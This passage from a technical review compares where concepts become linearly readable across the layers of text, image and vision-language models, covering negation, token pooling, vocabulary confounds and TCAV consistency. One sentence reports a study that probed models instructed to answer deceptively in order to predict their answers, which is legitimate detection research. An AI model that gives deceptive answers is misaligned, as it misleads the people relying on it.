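It is also unclear whether the depths refer to the same layers. Goldberg and colleagues tested images at nine depths and text at a different set of eight. The image percentages fit every fifth layer of a 40-layer stack, while the text percentages fit every fifth layer of a 32-layer stack. The image activations may have come from the vision encoder, in which case this is again a comparison of pixels with word vectors.

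The same paper offers a reason why a concept can be present at the input and still be easier to read later. Let $s_i$ be the score of token $i$ along a concept direction. Suppose an attention head uses that direction both to choose which tokens to read from and to write its output. Ignoring everything else in the layer, the new score is

$$s_i'=s_i+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}},$$

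where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive numbers that measure the head's strength. High-scoring tokens draw more from other high-scoring tokens, so they gain more. With $\lambda=\gamma=0.5$, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 move to 2.79, 1.66 and 0.50, and both gaps grow from 1 to more than 1.1. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the gap between any two tokens with different scores always grows under this rule. But the rule cannot create a difference, since tokens with equal scores stay equal. It works the same way for words and image patches, so a good word vector may give later layers something to amplify, which would make an early layer adequate without making it the best.

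The difference between text and images is clearer in separate models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) tests how well activations from each layer of a language model predict those from each layer of a vision transformer, and vice versa. Even early language layers could predict later vision layers, but early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly. The paper concludes that text models move away from surface form sooner. That is probably right, but the language models started from learned token vectors and the vision models from pixels, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

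### Text that arrives as characters

A single letter means about as little as a pixel, so the encoding explanation predicts that a text model that receives only characters has to build up meaning over several layers, as image models do. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied convolutional networks that received each sentence as a series of numbers standing for characters, with no word vectors. One design, VDCNN, classified texts by topic or sentiment, and Na and colleagues analysed four of its layers. The other, ByteNet, translated from English and had 15 encoder layers.

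For each unit, they collected the ten training sentences that activated it most and split them into phrases, words and parts of words. They repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence, fed it to the network, and kept the three pieces that activated the unit most. Without the repetition, longer pieces would tend to activate a unit more just because of their length.

One unit in ByteNet's first layer responded to brackets and hyphens. In the last layer, one unit responded to "what", "who" and "where", and another to "sure", "know" and "aware". A unit in VDCNN's last layer responded to phrases such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". More generally, lower layers had more units for words and parts of words and fewer for phrases, partly because their filters cover too few characters to span a long phrase.

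Na and colleagues also used GloVe and two other sets of pretrained vectors to measure how similar each unit's pieces were in meaning. In every task, the pieces tended to be more similar in deeper layers. They conclude that early units capture basic text patterns or symbols and deeper units capture more abstract meaning. There were exceptions, such as a unit in VDCNN's first layer that responded to 1999, 1969 and 1992. But all three years begin with "19", so the unit may have detected those two characters rather than the idea of a year.

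This progression is hard to explain if language alone makes concepts readable early. It resembles the progression from edges to objects in image models, but it may take fewer layers. In ByteNet, the size of the pieces changed a lot between the first and fifth layers but very little after that, and translation quality also stopped improving much beyond about six encoder layers. This may be because words have fixed spellings. "Dog" is always the same three letters in the same order, so a single filter three characters wide can detect it, whereas no fixed pattern of pixels appears in every photograph of a dog. The network still has to learn that "dog" and "puppy" are related, but it can recognise each word almost at once. Language may therefore give text some advantage even without word vectors.

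The evidence is limited to two old designs and to single units, which can miss concepts that a linear probe would find.

### Images that arrive already encoded

Vision-language models provide the opposite test, because their language model receives the output of a vision encoder instead of pixels. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports that the vision encoder recognises attributes in its shallow to middle layers and specific kinds of object from the middle layers on. If early layers suit probing because their input is already encoded, object concepts should be readable as soon as the encoder's output enters the language model.

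Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested this in Gemma 3 4B. They recorded the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words to get a concept direction derived only from text. They then adjusted a plain grey image until its activation at that layer pointed in the same direction, and asked GPT-5, which had not been used to make the image, what it depicted. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the text direction must have corresponded to visual features of Jupiter at that layer.

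Wybitul and colleagues tried more than 100 concepts at seven of Gemma's 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the images for animals, about 70% for seasons, half for activities and 30% for celebrations. Images for famous people and nationalities failed at every layer. Recognition fell sharply for almost every category at layers 15 and 20, in the middle of the network, and recovered only partly in later layers. InternVL 3 8B, which they tested only on animals, had no such dip, so the dip may be specific to Gemma.

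The percentages are less impressive because GPT-5 was told the category. For seasons, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Some of the images also contained written words that described the concept, and Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. On the other hand, a failure may only mean that the search did not find a good image, so the results set a lower limit on how well words and images correspond.

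In a simpler test from the same paper, closer to an ordinary probe, Wybitul and colleagues compared the directions for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. From layer 1 to about layer 15, and again from about layer 22, each word's direction was more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In InternVL this was also true in the middle layers. Directions learned from text alone could thus be used to distinguish the photographs at layer 1, though apples and oranges are easy to distinguish because their colours differ.

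In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied single image patches in 15 vision-language models. For each patch vector, they found the five most similar word vectors among those the language model produces when given roughly three million captions. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words described the patch or something else in the picture. By this fairly generous standard, 68% of the patch vectors were interpretable on average, and more than half were interpretable at every layer of every model. When the researchers compared the same patches with the embedding table instead, only 32% were interpretable.

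The lower figure arises because patch vectors at the input and in early layers were most similar to word vectors from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16. Encoded images therefore seem to start further along in the model's processing than text does. They were readable even in the models that used DINOv2, an encoder that did not learn from language. Only the projector learned from captions, while the encoder and the language model stayed fixed.

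Other studies of vision-language models agree in part. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) conclude that image tokens start with far more meaning than text tokens. At layer 0 of PaliGemma, the nearest neighbours of an image patch were patches with related content, while those of a word were mostly variants of the same word. But the test used four words and a hand-picked patch, and nearest neighbours can miss information that a probe would find. They also copied image vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, which hardly changed the model's output, whereas doing the same with text vectors changed it drastically. This fits the idea that encoded images need little further processing, but the text positions include the one that the model predicts from, so overwriting them would disrupt the output in any case.

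*Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) measures the share of directions at each layer that respond selectively to objects, which is closer to a measure of readability. This share fell from the shallow to the middle layers in all three models, then rose again in deeper layers of Gemma and LLaVA but stayed low in Qwen. The paper suggests that object information becomes more spread out in the middle layers, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses it.

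All of this supports probing early layers for encoded images, where "early" means early in the language model. LLaVA's vision encoder has 24 layers and its language model has 32, so the language model's layer 1 is layer 25 of 56 when counted from the pixels, at a relative depth of 0.45.

### Why Capsule Lens scored encoded images near chance

Tang and colleagues' capsules barely separated visual concepts in LLaVA's projector or in either language model, with scores of 0.503 to 0.507. A capsule can fail where a linear probe succeeds, so these scores may not contradict the evidence that concepts are readable early. For example, suppose three inputs with a concept have the activations (10, 5, 1), (10, 0, 1) and (10, −5, 1), and three without it have (10, 4, −1), (10, 0, −1) and (10, −4, −1). A linear probe can separate the groups perfectly by the sign of the third number. A capsule fitted to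 the first group has its axis along (10, 0, 1) and a distance limit of 0.105. The inputs without the concept are at distances of at most 0.089, and their lengths are also within the capsule's limits. The capsule therefore includes all six inputs, and its separation score is 0.5.

The large first number, which all six inputs share, causes the failure. Subtracting the overall mean, (10, 0, 0), changes the axis to (0, 0, 1). The capsule then contains only the three inputs with the concept, so the score is 1. Tang and colleagues' formulas don't include this subtraction. Wybitul and colleagues subtract a baseline from both word and image activations because the shared part would otherwise dominate the cosine similarities.

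Pooling may also matter, because an object that fills 30% of a picture contributes only part of an average over all patches. On everyday photographs, Goldberg and colleagues' probes reached an F1 of 0.83 using the highest patch score, but 0.67 using the average score.

Loose capsule boundaries explain less of the poor separation for visual concepts than for lexical ones. A single unusual example can widen a capsule a lot, so Tang and colleagues tried ignoring the most extreme 20% of examples when setting each limit. The average separation rose by only 0.061 for visual concepts, compared with 0.140 for lexical concepts, and the capsules missed far more new examples. Visual concepts do seem to occupy broad, overlapping regions. But a concept direction requires only a consistent difference between inputs with and without the concept, and the capsule scores do not measure that.

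### What a controlled test would need

The evidence so far suggests that concepts are readable early mainly because of how the input is encoded, rather than because it is language. Characters required several layers of processing, while encoded images carried recognisable content from the first layer. The question is far from settled, though, because no two of these studies used both the same concepts and the same method of reading them.

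A controlled test would use concepts that can appear in both text and images, such as "dog". One probe would detect whether a sentence mentions a dog, and another whether a photograph contains one. The sentences would have to refer to dogs in many ways, and the test set would need words that the text probe had not seen in training, such as "poodle", so that it could not succeed by memorising words.

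A direct comparison would use four networks. Two would take the same sentences, one as characters and the other as word vectors, and two would take the same photographs, one as pixels and the other as encoder outputs. All four should have the same design and size and learn the same task, since the training target strongly affects the last layers. Every layer, including the input, would get the same kind of linear probe, with the same pooling and number of examples. Probing networks with random weights would show how much of any improvement comes from the design alone.

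Photographs of printed sentences could be a fifth kind of input, because they contain language but reach the network as pixels. If the input's encoding determines where concepts become readable, the concepts in these sentences should become readable in late layers, even though a person would find the same words there as in ordinary text input.

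## Concepts that depend on context, and which token is read

The case for early layers assumes that the concept is lexical. Negated sentiment is contextual, meaning that it depends on how words combine, and a small example shows why layer 0 fails for it. Suppose four words have the layer-0 vectors good = (1, 0), bad = (−1, 0), not = (0, 1) and very = (0, −1), and a probe reads the sum of the vectors in a phrase.

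| Phrase | Sentiment | Sum of vectors | Product of the two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | positive | (1, −1) | −1 |
| not bad | positive | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| very bad | negative | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| not good | negative | (1, 1) | 1 |

No line separates the positive phrases from the negative ones. A linear probe gives a sum $x$ the score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, and the two sums in each class add up to (0, 0), so

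$$s(1,-1)+s(-1,1)=2b=s(-1,-1)+s(1,1).$$

As with the four-pixel strips, the two scores on the left have the same total as the two on the right, so no threshold can be below both left scores and above both right scores. A layer that multiplies the two coordinates solves the problem, as the last column of the table shows.

Better word vectors would not help, because the two positive phrases contain the same four words as the two negative ones, so the totals are equal for any vectors of any dimension. Separate weights for the first and second word would not help either, since "very" and "not" come first in both classes. A probe that reads only the last word gets the same vector for "very good" as for "not good".

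A transformer block can solve the problem in two steps. First, attention adds the vector of "not" to that of "good", which puts (1, 1) at the position of "good". Then two units of the MLP compute $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0,-x_1-x_2)$. Their outputs sum to 0 for the positive phrases and 2 for the negative ones. The MLP could not do this without attention, because it processes each position separately. The pooled result would still be a sum of one term per word, and the proof would still apply.

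A probe on layer 0 can still score well on a contextual concept if the test set is unbalanced. Suppose nine phrases in ten contain "very" and the other contains "not". A probe that uses only the words "good" and "bad" is right 90% of the time, but it gets every negated phrase wrong.

### Truth and negation in Llama

The same thing happens in a real model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But when the researchers applied the same probes to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the AUC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, which means that the probes ranked almost every false statement above almost every true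 one. They had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the probes worked on both sets.

Poulis and colleagues also compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the non-reversing direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the non-reversing direction accounted for more than the reversing one. The truth classifier that Keller and Eisenmann describe also read layer 12, in a closely related model. According to Poulis and colleagues, the two-direction structure that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found there belongs to a transitional stage of the computation.

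Even the simple statements depend on context. The pair "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" contains the same words as the pair "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France", so the proof about "not good" applies to them too. The model has apparently combined the city with the country by layer 4, but it doesn't combine the result with "not" until the middle layers.

Statements that need more steps became readable in even later layers. The truth of equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and of statements about how many cities in a list of five are in Germany emerged much later than that of simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on such lists reached an AUC of only 0.82. Most of the drop in AUC appeared once the list had three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. The harder statements are also longer, though, so length may explain part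 of the delay.

A related concept is the answer a model is about to give. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes work in which Long and colleagues instructed models to answer truthfully or deceptively, or gave neither instruction, and trained probes to predict the answer. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (relative depth 0.44) and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (0.5).

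### The last token and the average

All the statements in Poulis and colleagues' data end in a full stop, and the probes read the vector of that last token. At layer 0, this vector is the same for every statement, so a probe there cannot distinguish the statements, even when their other words make the concept clear. A poor result at layer 0 may therefore reflect the choice of token and be weak evidence about the embedding table.

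Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, measured how large this effect can be. They used GPT-4o to write thousands of pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, one expressing ambition and the other not, such as "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". At layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's vector was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while a probe on the average of all the token vectors was right 87% of the time.

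The average works because it keeps a record of which words the text contains. If token $i$ has the vector $e_i$ and occurs $n_i$ times in a text of $N$ tokens, a probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w\cdot\frac1N\sum_i n_i e_i=\frac1N\sum_i n_i\,(w\cdot e_i).$$

This is a word count in which each token has a fixed weight, $w\cdot e_i$. The embedding table gives similar words similar weights, so a probe that has learned from "aim" can also recognise "strive". A plain word count could not do this unless "strive" appeared in its training data.

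The last token needs attention to bring it information from the other words. Leaving out rescaling, a single attention head in the first block changes the last token's vector from $e_{\text{last}}$ to

$$e_{\text{last}}+\sum_j \alpha_j V e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is now the vector of the token at position $j$, the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1 and $V$ is a learned matrix. The second term is a weighted average of the layer-0 vectors. Much of what the last token gains in the first block may thus be pooling, which the researcher could have done at layer 0. In Abdelwahab and colleagues' experiment, last-token accuracy jumped to 81% at layer 1, which is still below the 87% for the plain average at layer 0. It reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. The average did better across most layers, but its lead narrowed with depth.

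Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found a larger gap with mathematical concepts, such as "ring" and "metric space". A language model wrote up to 90 texts about each concept and was told not to name it, but 38% of the texts did. The concept direction was the mean activation for the concept's texts minus the mean over all concepts. Gangloff scored each text along this direction, leaving that text out of the calculation, and measured how well the scores separated the concept's texts from all others. The test used 136 of the collection's 201 concepts. The table shows the average AUC in R1-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer model from DeepSeek.

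| Layer | Last token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 27 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The other three models gave similar results. With the last token, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.50 at layer 0 and 0.72 to 0.79 from about a quarter of the depth to the second-to-last layer. With the average, it was 0.90 to 0.91 at layer 0 and 0.95 to 0.97 over the same deeper layers.

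A probe that reads only the last token finds nothing about these concepts at layer 0 of R1-Qwen-7B, and deeper layers raise the score by up to 0.28. When the probe reads the average over tokens instead, deeper layers add at most 0.05, and layer 27 scores slightly lower than layer 0. Both columns use the same model and texts.

In Gangloff's data, unlike Abdelwahab and colleagues', the last token never came close to catching up. Gangloff's texts are longer (up to 200 words, compared with one to three sentences), so the last token's vector has to combine information from more text. Gangloff also used a difference of means, which can't correct for whatever else that vector contains, as a trained probe can.

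Averaging can hide a concept that appears only briefly, as Abdelwahab and colleagues showed with 50 stories of 32 sentences each. Only the 11th and 22nd sentences expressed ambition. At layer 13, the score from a probe on the latest word's vector rose above its threshold during those two sentences and fell below it afterwards. A probe on the running average of all the word vectors so far did not show this pattern. By the end of the 11th sentence, that sentence makes up only about an eleventh of the average.

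Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than register which words occur. But the running average also came from layer 13, where the vectors already include context, so its failure shows that averaging over a long text at any layer dilutes a brief concept. To test whether word counts are enough, one could average the layer-0 vectors over the current sentence alone.

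### How much of it is vocabulary

One objection to high accuracy at layer 0 is that the probe has only picked up the vocabulary of the texts. For averaged vectors this is true, as the formula for the average shows. Abdelwahab and colleagues matched the sentence structure within each pair, but a probe can still get the answer from words like "aim" and "reach".

Gangloff tested the objection by repeating the analysis without a language model. The analysis removed common words such as "the" from each text, then listed the remaining words and pairs of neighbouring words. A word counted for more if it was frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. A standard method then compressed each list to 512 numbers, so that texts on the same subject were close together even if they shared few words. These word statistics separated the concepts with an AUC of 0.98, higher than any layer of any model with either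 kind of pooling. Part of their advantage may come from the weighting, since a plain average of token vectors gives "the" as much weight as "quotient".

A good separation score in these texts is therefore no evidence that a network represents a concept beyond its vocabulary. To look for such evidence, Gangloff sorted the texts into 20 equal bins by word-statistics score and compared only texts within the same bin. In the deeper layers, averaged activations still reached an AUC of 0.76 to 0.80, which Gangloff reads as a sign that their advantage over the last token is partly non-lexical. However, the bins are too wide to settle this, because the 136 concepts have at most about 12,000 texts in total, so a bin may hold around 600 and can contain all 90 texts about a concept. Word statistics still reached 0.86 within the bins, so vocabulary could also explain the activations' scores.

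Another experiment in the same paper goes beyond vocabulary. It used 2,604 statements about whether an object belongs to a mathematical category, such as "ℤ is an abelian group", where ℤ is the set of whole numbers. A group is abelian if the order in which two elements are combined does not matter. The symmetric group S₃, which consists of the ways to rearrange three things, is a group but not an abelian one. Gangloff calls this a near miss. The probe read the last token and was tested on distinguishing true statements from false ones about a category absent from its training data.

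The probe separated near misses from true members with an AUC of about 0.85 in R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 in the larger R1-Qwen-32B. The same kind of probe trained on word counts reached 0.20, far worse than guessing. When Gangloff held out an object instead of a category, the word-count probe reached 0.58, while the results on activations hardly changed.

Word counts fail here for the same reason as in the negation example. "ℤ is an abelian group" and "S₃ is not an abelian group" are true, while "ℤ is not an abelian group" and "S₃ is an abelian group" are false. Both pairs contain the same words, so no set of word weights can classify all four correctly. Gangloff made 72 comparisons of this kind, in different wordings. The probe got 66 right at layer 20 of R1-Qwen-7B and 68 at layer 24. In R1-Qwen-32B, it got all 72 right from layer 28 of 64 onwards.

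This answers the objection for the deeper layers of these two models, but not for layer 0, where the averaged vectors cannot contain more than the word counts do. The objection also still holds for the directions that Gangloff computed from whole texts, which distinguished members of a category from non-members with an AUC of 0.44 to 0.67, no better than word statistics. Texts about S₃ even scored higher than texts about ℤ on the direction for "abelian group".

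A different choice of token and texts recovered much of the missing information. Gangloff took questions such as "Is ℤ an abelian group?" and read the last token of the object's name, before the question had mentioned the category. The direction was the mean for members minus the mean for non-members, and it reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89 on held-out objects. The texts, the token and the comparison group all changed at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to the token alone. Still, a fact about an object is plausibly easiest to read at the object's name, and a researcher who looks only at the last token of a text could miss it.

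### Emotion

A text can name an emotion, as in "I was furious", or only imply it, as in "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball". *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) used data with both kinds of description to probe Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, for ten emotions. The probes used the average over all tokens. Accuracy rose from layer 0, stayed near its peak from about layer 8 to layer 17, and then declined towards the output. The peak was 63.6%, at layer 11. A classifier based on word statistics reached 54.6%, which is a more useful comparison than the 10% expected from guessing.

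The probe could thus get most of its performance from the words alone, and the middle layers added nine points. With 800 test descriptions, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The peak was probably modest partly because the emotions included close pairs such as "afraid" and "terrified", which Bollepally and colleagues found harder to separate than emotions with less in common.

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, tried to remove emotion vocabulary by writing 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it. One grief scene describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate and a small urn. For comparison, 96 neutral scenes covered the same topics. In six Llama and Gemma models, probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones with an AUC of 1.000, starting in early layers.

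Telling the eight emotions apart was harder, and it depended on middle to late layers and more on emotion words. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC fell from 0.999 for texts that named the emotion to 0.934 for the scenes that did not. In the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, it fell by less than 2%.

Keeman concludes that the models do not merely spot keywords. This holds for emotion words, but the check used fixed lists of about 20 to 25 words per emotion, and other words, such as "urn", can signal grief as clearly as "grief" itself. The design limits this problem by spreading each emotion over three topics, so grief also appears in scenes about a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Even so, the perfect early scores for "emotional or neutral" could come from words that tend to occur in upsetting scenes. Word statistics trained on the same scenes, like Gangloff's,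 would be a stronger test than a list of keywords.

The exact peak layers in Keeman's study mean little. For texts with emotion words, the best layer was 18 in the base version of Llama-3-8B and 32, the last layer, in the instruction-tuned version. Both layers had an AUC of 1.000, so their rankings depended on tiny differences between nearly perfect layers.

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) also places emotion in the later part of the network. Its probes for an emotion and the factors that make it up gave erratic results in early layers, improved markedly in the middle, and settled near 100% in middle to late layers. A few factors peaked very early, but those probes did poorly when applied to later layers, which the paper treats as a sign that they had found something superficial. Poor transfer is weak evidence of that, because Gangloff found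 that concept directions turn gradually from layer to layer, and that directions computed from random groups of texts turn just as fast. An early-layer probe would therefore transfer poorly even if it had found the right concept.

Some contextual concepts are hard to read at any layer. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, probed eight models of up to about 3 billion parameters for unsafe content, using the layer that did best on a validation set. F1 scores were 0.94 to 0.99 for prompts about finance, but only 0.68 to 0.75 for disguised hate speech. Calling every text hateful would score 0.67 if half the test texts were hateful. Ermellino and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of explicit word cues. Larger models may do better.

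### Personality

Personality traits seem to become readable much earlier. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) trained probes to predict which of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each of 60 statements from a standard questionnaire measures. In all the models they tested, accuracy rose steeply, was high by a relative depth of about 0.2, and stayed high to the last layer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it peaked at layer 16 of 32.

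The early rise makes sense if the task is mostly lexical, and Harada and Hamada themselves suggest that common vocabulary and evaluative language supply many of the cues. The probes read the last token of a prompt that always ended in the same list of trait names, so at layer 0 that token held no information about the statement. The steep rise may therefore mainly show how quickly attention carries the statement's words to the end of the prompt. Probing the average of the statement's own tokens at layer 0 would show how much of the task the words alone can solve. With only 60 statements, each one shifts the accuracy by 1.7 points, so the peak at layer 16 is uncertain.

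Harada and Hamada contrast their result with two earlier studies that located personality in the middle to upper layers or the deepest ones. Those studies examined the personality a model adopts in its own replies. A model can recognise that a statement is about extraversion from little more than the words in the statement. But replying like an extravert affects which words come next, and the later layers prepare those words.

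## How much the result changes from layer to layer

Probes often detect a concept about equally well at many neighbouring layers. Harada and Hamada's personality probes, for example, stayed accurate from about a fifth of the way through the model to the last layer. These layers may not be interchangeable, because similar accuracy only shows that some direction separates the examples at each layer. The direction and its effect on the output may still change from layer to layer.

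This can happen even in a linear network. Suppose one layer produces two numbers, $(c, s)$, where $c$ is 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others, and $s$ varies widely for unrelated reasons. The next layer computes $(c, s-2c)$, and the class score is the sum of these two numbers, $s-c$, so the concept lowers the class score by 1. At both layers, a support vector machine separates the groups using only the first number, so its CAV is (1, 0). The gradient of the class score is (−1, 1) at the first layer and (1, 1) at the second. Every input therefore has a sensitivity of −1 at the first layer and 1 at the second, so the TCAV score rises from 0 to 1 while the support vector machine's accuracy stays at 100%.

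The second score is misleading. At this network's second layer, an input with the concept has a higher first number and a lower second number. The classifier gives the second number no weight because the spread of $s$ makes it useless for telling the groups apart, but the difference of means includes it. The difference of means gives the direction (1, 0) at the first layer and (1, −2) at the second, and the sensitivity is −1 at both.

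The same holds for any affine layer, which is one that computes $Ma+b$ from its input $a$. If $u$ is the difference of means before the layer, the difference after it is $Mu$, and by the chain rule

$$\nabla g(Ma+b)\cdot Mu=\big(M^\top\nabla g(Ma+b)\big)\cdot u.$$

The right-hand side is the sensitivity before the layer, so the TCAV score cannot change if the examples are the same. This is not guaranteed when the direction comes from a classifier.

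### Directions with the same effect

CAVs from two layers are hard to compare number by number. The layers may differ in size, and even if they don't, the fifth neuron of one layer usually has nothing to do with the fifth neuron of the next. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare what the directions do. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activation $a$ at one layer into the activation at a later one. A direction $v_1$ at the first layer and a direction $v_2$ at the second are consistent if, for every input,

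$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2.$$

A push along $v_1$ then has exactly the same result as a push along $v_2$, whatever the rest of the network computes.

Few functions allow this. The difference $f(a+v_1)-f(a)$ has to be the same vector for every $a$, so its derivative is zero and $f'(a+v_1)=f'(a)$. In other words, the slope of $f$ repeats with every step of $v_1$. Integrating gives

$$f(a)=g(a)+Ma+b,$$

where $g$ repeats with period $v_1$ and $M$ is a matrix other than zero. Affine layers have this form, but most networks also contain functions such as $\max(0,x)$. If $v_1$ adds 1 to a neuron just before this function, the result rises by 1 when the neuron was at 2, by 0.5 when it was at −0.5, and not at all when it was at −3. No single $v_2$ can match all three.

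The proof allows $g$ to be constant along $v_1$ and vary in any way in other directions, a case that matters in language models. If no block between two layers of a residual stream uses a direction, a change along it reaches the later layer unaltered, apart from rescaling. A concept direction can therefore stay the same for many layers, at least until some block uses it.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far real CAVs are from being consistent. They scaled $v_1$ and $v_2$, the vectors at the first and second layer, to about 1% of the typical length of an activation and computed the distance between $f(a+v_1)$ and $f(a)+v_2$. For the concept "striped" late in a ResNet-50, this error was smaller for the real CAVs than for random directions or CAVs trained on random pictures, but larger than for a $v_2$ optimised to match $v_1$, whose error was still above zero. So the CAVs of neighbouring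 layers have related effects, but no vector at the second layer exactly reproduced the effect of the first layer's CAV.

Exact agreement on every input is a strict standard. A TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so two inconsistent directions can still give the same score.

### Readable layers with opposite scores

Results often agree from layer to layer, but there are clear exceptions. To find them, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial pictures that each contain four coloured and textured shapes. A network classifies the pictures by combinations such as "solid red squares", so the researchers know which concepts should matter. At every layer they used, probes recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy, yet crosses appeared to count in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next.

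In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CAVs for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. The TCAV scores for tigers and leopards indicated that stripes had no influence at the earlier layers but a positive influence at block 4.1, the second-to-last block. Someone who probed only one layer could have reported either result, depending on the layer, and the probe would have been highly accurate in both cases.

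To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues computed the share $p$ of layers where the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, which is usually close to 0.5. Their consistency score, $|2p-1|$, is 1 if all layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they are evenly split. The mean consistency score was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of 16 concepts and 6 classes in the ResNet-50. The share of layers in the majority is $(1+|2p-1|)/2$, so on average about 92% and 93% of the layers were on the same side.

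The averages include a sizeable minority of bad cases. For 23% of the concept–class pairs in Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50, the score was 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers gave results that contradicted the rest. The eight ResNet-50 layers, from block 3.0 to block 4.1, were all in the later part of the network, and a wider range might well have given less consistent results.

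Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs at different layers capture different parts of a concept. They generated images that strongly activate each CAV, and those for "car" contained box-like shapes at earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars at later ones. If so, the scores conflict less than they seem to, because the influence of boxy shapes on a class need not be the same as the influence of cars. The images are only qualitative evidence, though, and the linear example above shows that scores can flip without any change in what the network has computed about the concept.

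Agreement between layers can also mislead, because a probe that makes the same mistake at every layer will give consistent scores. In another experiment, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested concepts that doctors use, such as irregular streaks. Many of these TCAV scores agreed across layers and matched medical expectations. But when the researchers made each CAV by comparing pictures that had a feature with pictures that lacked it, concepts with opposite meanings had similar CAVs. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the CAVs did not represent the concepts they were named after.

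### Why penultimate-layer scores are all or nothing

The same melanoma network gave a positive score for the presence of a ruler in the picture at block 3.4 and a negative one at block 4.2, although the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point. Part of the explanation may be that block 4.2 is the last one. After it, a ResNet-50 only averages over positions and computes a weighted sum for each class, so the class score is an affine function of the activation:

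$$g_k(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k$$

The gradient of this function is $w_k$ for every input. The sensitivity is therefore $w_k\cdot v$ for every input as well, and either all inputs in the class have a positive sensitivity or none do:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w_k\cdot v>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An average over many CAVs can still lie between 0 and 1, but it is then only the share of CAVs on one side of a boundary and doesn't measure differences between inputs. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left such layers out of their main experiments.

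The result is a very coarse measure of a concept direction, since a large change in the direction can leave it the same and a small change can reverse it. For example, with $w_k=(2,1)$, the directions (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1) are 143 degrees apart, but both have a positive product with $w_k$ (0.4 and 1), so the result is 1 for both. The direction (0.4, −0.9) is only 13 degrees from the first, but its product is −0.1, so the result is 0.

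### Agreement with the penultimate layer

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, make use of this coarseness. If one only needs the sign of $w_k\cdot v$, there is no need to compute a gradient for each input, and if earlier layers give the same scores anyway, the penultimate layer can stand in for them. The shortcut cut running time by 13 to 32% in their tests. It is only valid if the scores do agree, which they measured for a set of concepts $C$ with

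$$A=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big(1-|T_c-T'_c|\big),$$

where $T_c$ and $T'_c$ are the TCAV scores of concept $c$ at the two layers. In other words, agreement is 1 minus the mean absolute difference. They derived it by asking whether both scores fall on the same side of a threshold and averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The layers disagree only while the threshold lies between the two scores.

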